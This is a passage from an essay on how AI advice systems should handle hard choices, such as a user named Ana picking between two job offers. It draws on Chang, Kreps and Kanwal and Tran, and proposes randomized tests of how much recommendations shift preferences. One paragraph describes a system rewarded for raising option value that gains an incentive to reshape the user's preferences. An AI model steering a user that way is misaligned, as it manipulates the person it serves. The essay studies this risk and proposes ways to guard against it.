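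Even this could steer her, because a question about dollars may draw her attention to pay. The system could reverse the question for half its users and ask whether they would give up choosing their projects for $10,000. If the two groups gave very different answers, the developers would know that the wording had affected them.

A forecast adds a number that favours one job, so it is more likely than a shortlist to influence an undecided person. Chang observes that people can treat a machine's output as settling the matter, ignore it or do something in between, and she warns against treating biased outputs as prophecies. Saying whom the forecast describes would help. If the system tells Ana, "Of people with similar records, 62% took the well-paid job," she can weigh that as she likes because it is a claim about other people, whereas "You will prefer the well-paid job" could lead her to treat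 an open question as closed. She may want to think about the jobs herself before hearing either, and the system can wait for her to ask.

### What it is worth to keep both offers open

A shortlist is most useful if Ana can put off signing. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one from it later. Such a person may prefer a set of two options to either option alone. Kreps showed that, under certain conditions, people who choose this way behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

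Suppose that by next month Ana will care mostly about pay or mostly about freedom, and that the two are equally likely.

| What she has | Value if she cares about pay | Value if she cares about freedom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| B only | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Both offers | 10 | 8 | 9 |

If she has to sign today, A is the better choice on average. If she can wait until she knows her taste, she will take A in one case and B in the other, and the average rises to 9, so waiting is worth up to 2 points to her. A system that compared only the two jobs would recommend signing for A, when it might be better to ask both firms for another month.

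Ana's wish to wait cannot confirm the assumption that her two possible tastes are equally likely. Sadowski notes in *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) that standard models of this kind cannot separate a person's possible tastes from how likely she thinks they are. For example, suppose Ana has an 80% chance of a taste that values A at 6.25 and B at 3.125, and a 20% chance of one that values A at 10 and B at 20. The averages are again 7 for A, 6.5 for B and 9 for both, so she would pay just as much to wait.

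But she would later choose A half the time in the first case and 80% of the time in the second. Ahn and Sarver (2021) show how to identify both the chances and the values from which options people keep open and what they later choose. They also describe people who overlook some of their future tastes. Ana would be one of them if she saw no point in keeping B open and then wanted it a month later. An adviser could learn how common this is from many users, but hardly from one person who signs once.

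More options are not always better. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's model to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves. If Ana suspects that a signing bonus will tempt her into a job she would regret, she may do better to turn that job down now.

Kreps's model fits discovered preferences better than constructed ones. It assumes Ana will learn her taste while both offers are still open, as she might if the freer firm let her try the work for a week. But her taste might form only after she signs, so that she comes to care about pay if she takes A and about freedom if she takes B. Then A is worth 10 and B is worth 8. Keeping both offers open is also worth 10, so waiting gains her nothing.

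If her taste forms while she deliberates, an extra month may still help. But the chance of each taste then depends on what she reads and hears during that month, including what the system tells her. If the system could ensure she came to care about pay, the value of having both offers would rise from 9 to 10, so a developer who rewarded the system for increasing that value would give it an incentive to change her.

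### Handing the choice back

Chang argues that machines should recognise hard choices and hand them back to people. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a team she now leads that is trying to build such systems. In recruitment, a system would flag candidates who are on a par, and the hiring committee would decide what mattered most. That decision would shape how the algorithm worked from then on. For people like Ana, the team is prototyping an app that identifies a hard choice, takes the user through the values at stake and then asks for a commitment that could resolve it. The project has a year of funding and uses simplified models.

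According to Cheng's (2025) *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang thinks predicting a person's commitment would not be enough, because human and machine values would still differ unless the person actually made the commitment.

In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang*, Chang was asked why this should matter if AI handled all the easy cases well. She compared AI to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a particular person and move to a particular city. Each choice may be perfectly reasonable, but a child who always complied would become the person the parents had in mind. This is Chang's best argument because it concerns the whole series of choices, while the loss seems small to someone observing a single decision. Developers can apply it by counting how many of Ana's hard choices her system has settled for her.

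An app that asks for a commitment could produce it. The app picks the values to discuss, and Ana might commit to freedom because it came up last. Chang also holds that people can withdraw a commitment a minute later, so a system that permanently raised Ana's weight on freedom would hold her to a commitment she was entitled to drop. The developers could reduce both problems by varying the order of the values and asking her again before the next big decision.

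Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, also wants people to keep their hard choices, whatever the stakes. He points out that we already let machines trade shares and drive cars, so high stakes alone can't be a reason not to delegate. He thinks delegation should depend on whether a right answer exists. Where there is none, people are "not detectives but authors" of their lives.

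By that standard, a system should leave the user to choose between chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream, an example of parity in Chang's interview. Someone who had to commit herself at every meal would have less time for the decisions that shape her life. The stakes matter because they help determine whether a choice without a right answer deserves her attention.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the premise that AI systems will change people's preferences whatever their designers do. They propose that a system should aim at a person's well-being within five limits:

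- **Inner coherence.** The system should not set a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as no advice.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system should not worsen factual mistakes that affect what she wants.
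- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should protect her future options.

The last limit would often favour asking the firms for another month. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as later approval, since suggestible Ana would probably approve of whichever job the system had named. Bounded influence is the main protection against that. Without advice, Ana has a 55% chance of coming to prefer A, and a recommendation of A raises it to 80%. If the developers capped the shift at 10 percentage points, the system could not recommend A.

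Kanwal and Tran's formula can miss influence, however, because it compares a person's average preferences under the system with her average preferences under the baseline. Suppose the system tosses a coin to decide which job to recommend. Ana's chance of preferring A is then 80% half the time and 30% the other half, which averages 55%, the same as without advice. The measured influence would be zero, although each recommendation shifts that chance by 25 percentage points. Measuring the shift separately for each recommendation would fix this.

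Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education it might be a human tutor instead of no help. If Ana's baseline were a friend who would have recommended A just as persuasively, the system's influence would count as zero. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline and the size of the limits open, and describe their work as a sketch. They also think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, which is sensible. A tool that Ana uses once to compare pensions needs less scrutiny than a chatbot she talks to every evening.

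### The case for recommending anyway

Sometimes handing a choice back would be silly or dangerous. Wang notes that a self-driving car that returned every hard choice to the driver would defeat its purpose and create serious hazards. If two routes are on a par and the junction is 200 metres away, a navigation system should name one because the driver needs an answer quickly. If Ana can't decide between Lisbon and Barcelona for a weekend, letting a machine pick would do little harm.

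Ana might also ask for a verdict on the jobs. She may have thought about them for a week, understand that both are reasonable, and want somebody else to decide. Refusing would go against her wishes. The system could tell her, "Both jobs are reasonable for you, and I picked the freer one at random." This gives her a proposal to react to without claiming to know what she really wants. If she feels disappointed when she reads it, she has learned something, even if it isn't clear whether the feeling was there before.

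The philosopher John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that handing decisions to machines has a further benefit, which is that it can create responsibility gaps. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes an outcome for which nobody can properly be blamed. Danaher thinks such gaps are sometimes welcome, though most writers want to close them. His view is easiest to accept when every option is painful, as when a daughter must decide on her unconscious father's treatment. Ana is choosing between two good jobs, so she has less need of someone else to blame.

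Defenders of recommendations can also argue that no presentation is neutral. A shortlist has to put one job first, and an explanation has to leave things out. Kanwal and Tran agree that systems which structure people's choices are never neutral. If the system will influence Ana anyway, openly recommending a job may be more honest than quietly favouring one in a shortlist.

That is a good argument against slanted shortlists, but it doesn't show that all advice influences people equally. If putting a job first moves people by 2 points and recommending it moves them by 25, an undecided person has reason to want a shortlist rather than a recommendation. The system can also shuffle the jobs to cancel the effect of order across its users, though each user still sees one job first. Developers need to measure these effects to find out how large they are.

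### Withholding advice at random

The most direct way to measure bounded influence is to withhold some recommendations at random. The system first identifies users for whom its models disagree and records which job it would recommend to each. It then randomly shows each user either the recommendation or only the facts about both jobs. Later, researchers ask everyone which job they prefer, in different words from the system's. Comparing the two groups' answers shows how much the recommendation changed preferences relative to the facts alone.

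Suppose all the users are as suggestible as Ana, and the system picks A for half of them and B for the other half, without regard to what they would have preferred.

| Group | Prefer A | Prefer the job the system picked |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the recommendation | 55% | 75% |
| Saw only the facts | 55% | 50% |

Researchers who counted only how many people preferred A would find no effect, because some recommendations move people toward A and others move them away from it. But the second column shows an influence of 25 points, so the system must record its pick for everyone, including the people who never see it.

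An effect that large is easy to find. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. A popular service could recruit that many quickly, but a small careers office could not.

The facts may change preferences too, so a third group could receive no help from the system. If the facts moved people by 20 points and the recommendation added 2, most of the change would come from information that users could check. It would be more worrying if the facts moved people by 2 points and the recommendation added 20.

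Researchers should also ask twice, once before people sign and again some months later. A gap that appears before signing and soon fades would suggest a passing shift like those in the choice experiments. If the gap is still there after six months, it is harder to interpret, because time spent in the recommended job may have caused it.

Withholding plainly good advice could harm people, so the test should cover only choices on which the models disagree. Everyone should still hear that the third offer is worse, or that a firm is about to go bankrupt. A hospital that tested advice for patients like Thomas would have to give all of them the death rates. Users should also know that the service runs such tests and be able to opt out.

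The test measures average influence, so it can't show whether the system changed Ana's mind. It also doesn't establish how much influence is too much. But if recommendations shifted choices like hers by 25 points and conditional advice shifted them by 3, the developers could make conditional advice the default and give recommendations only to users who ask for them.
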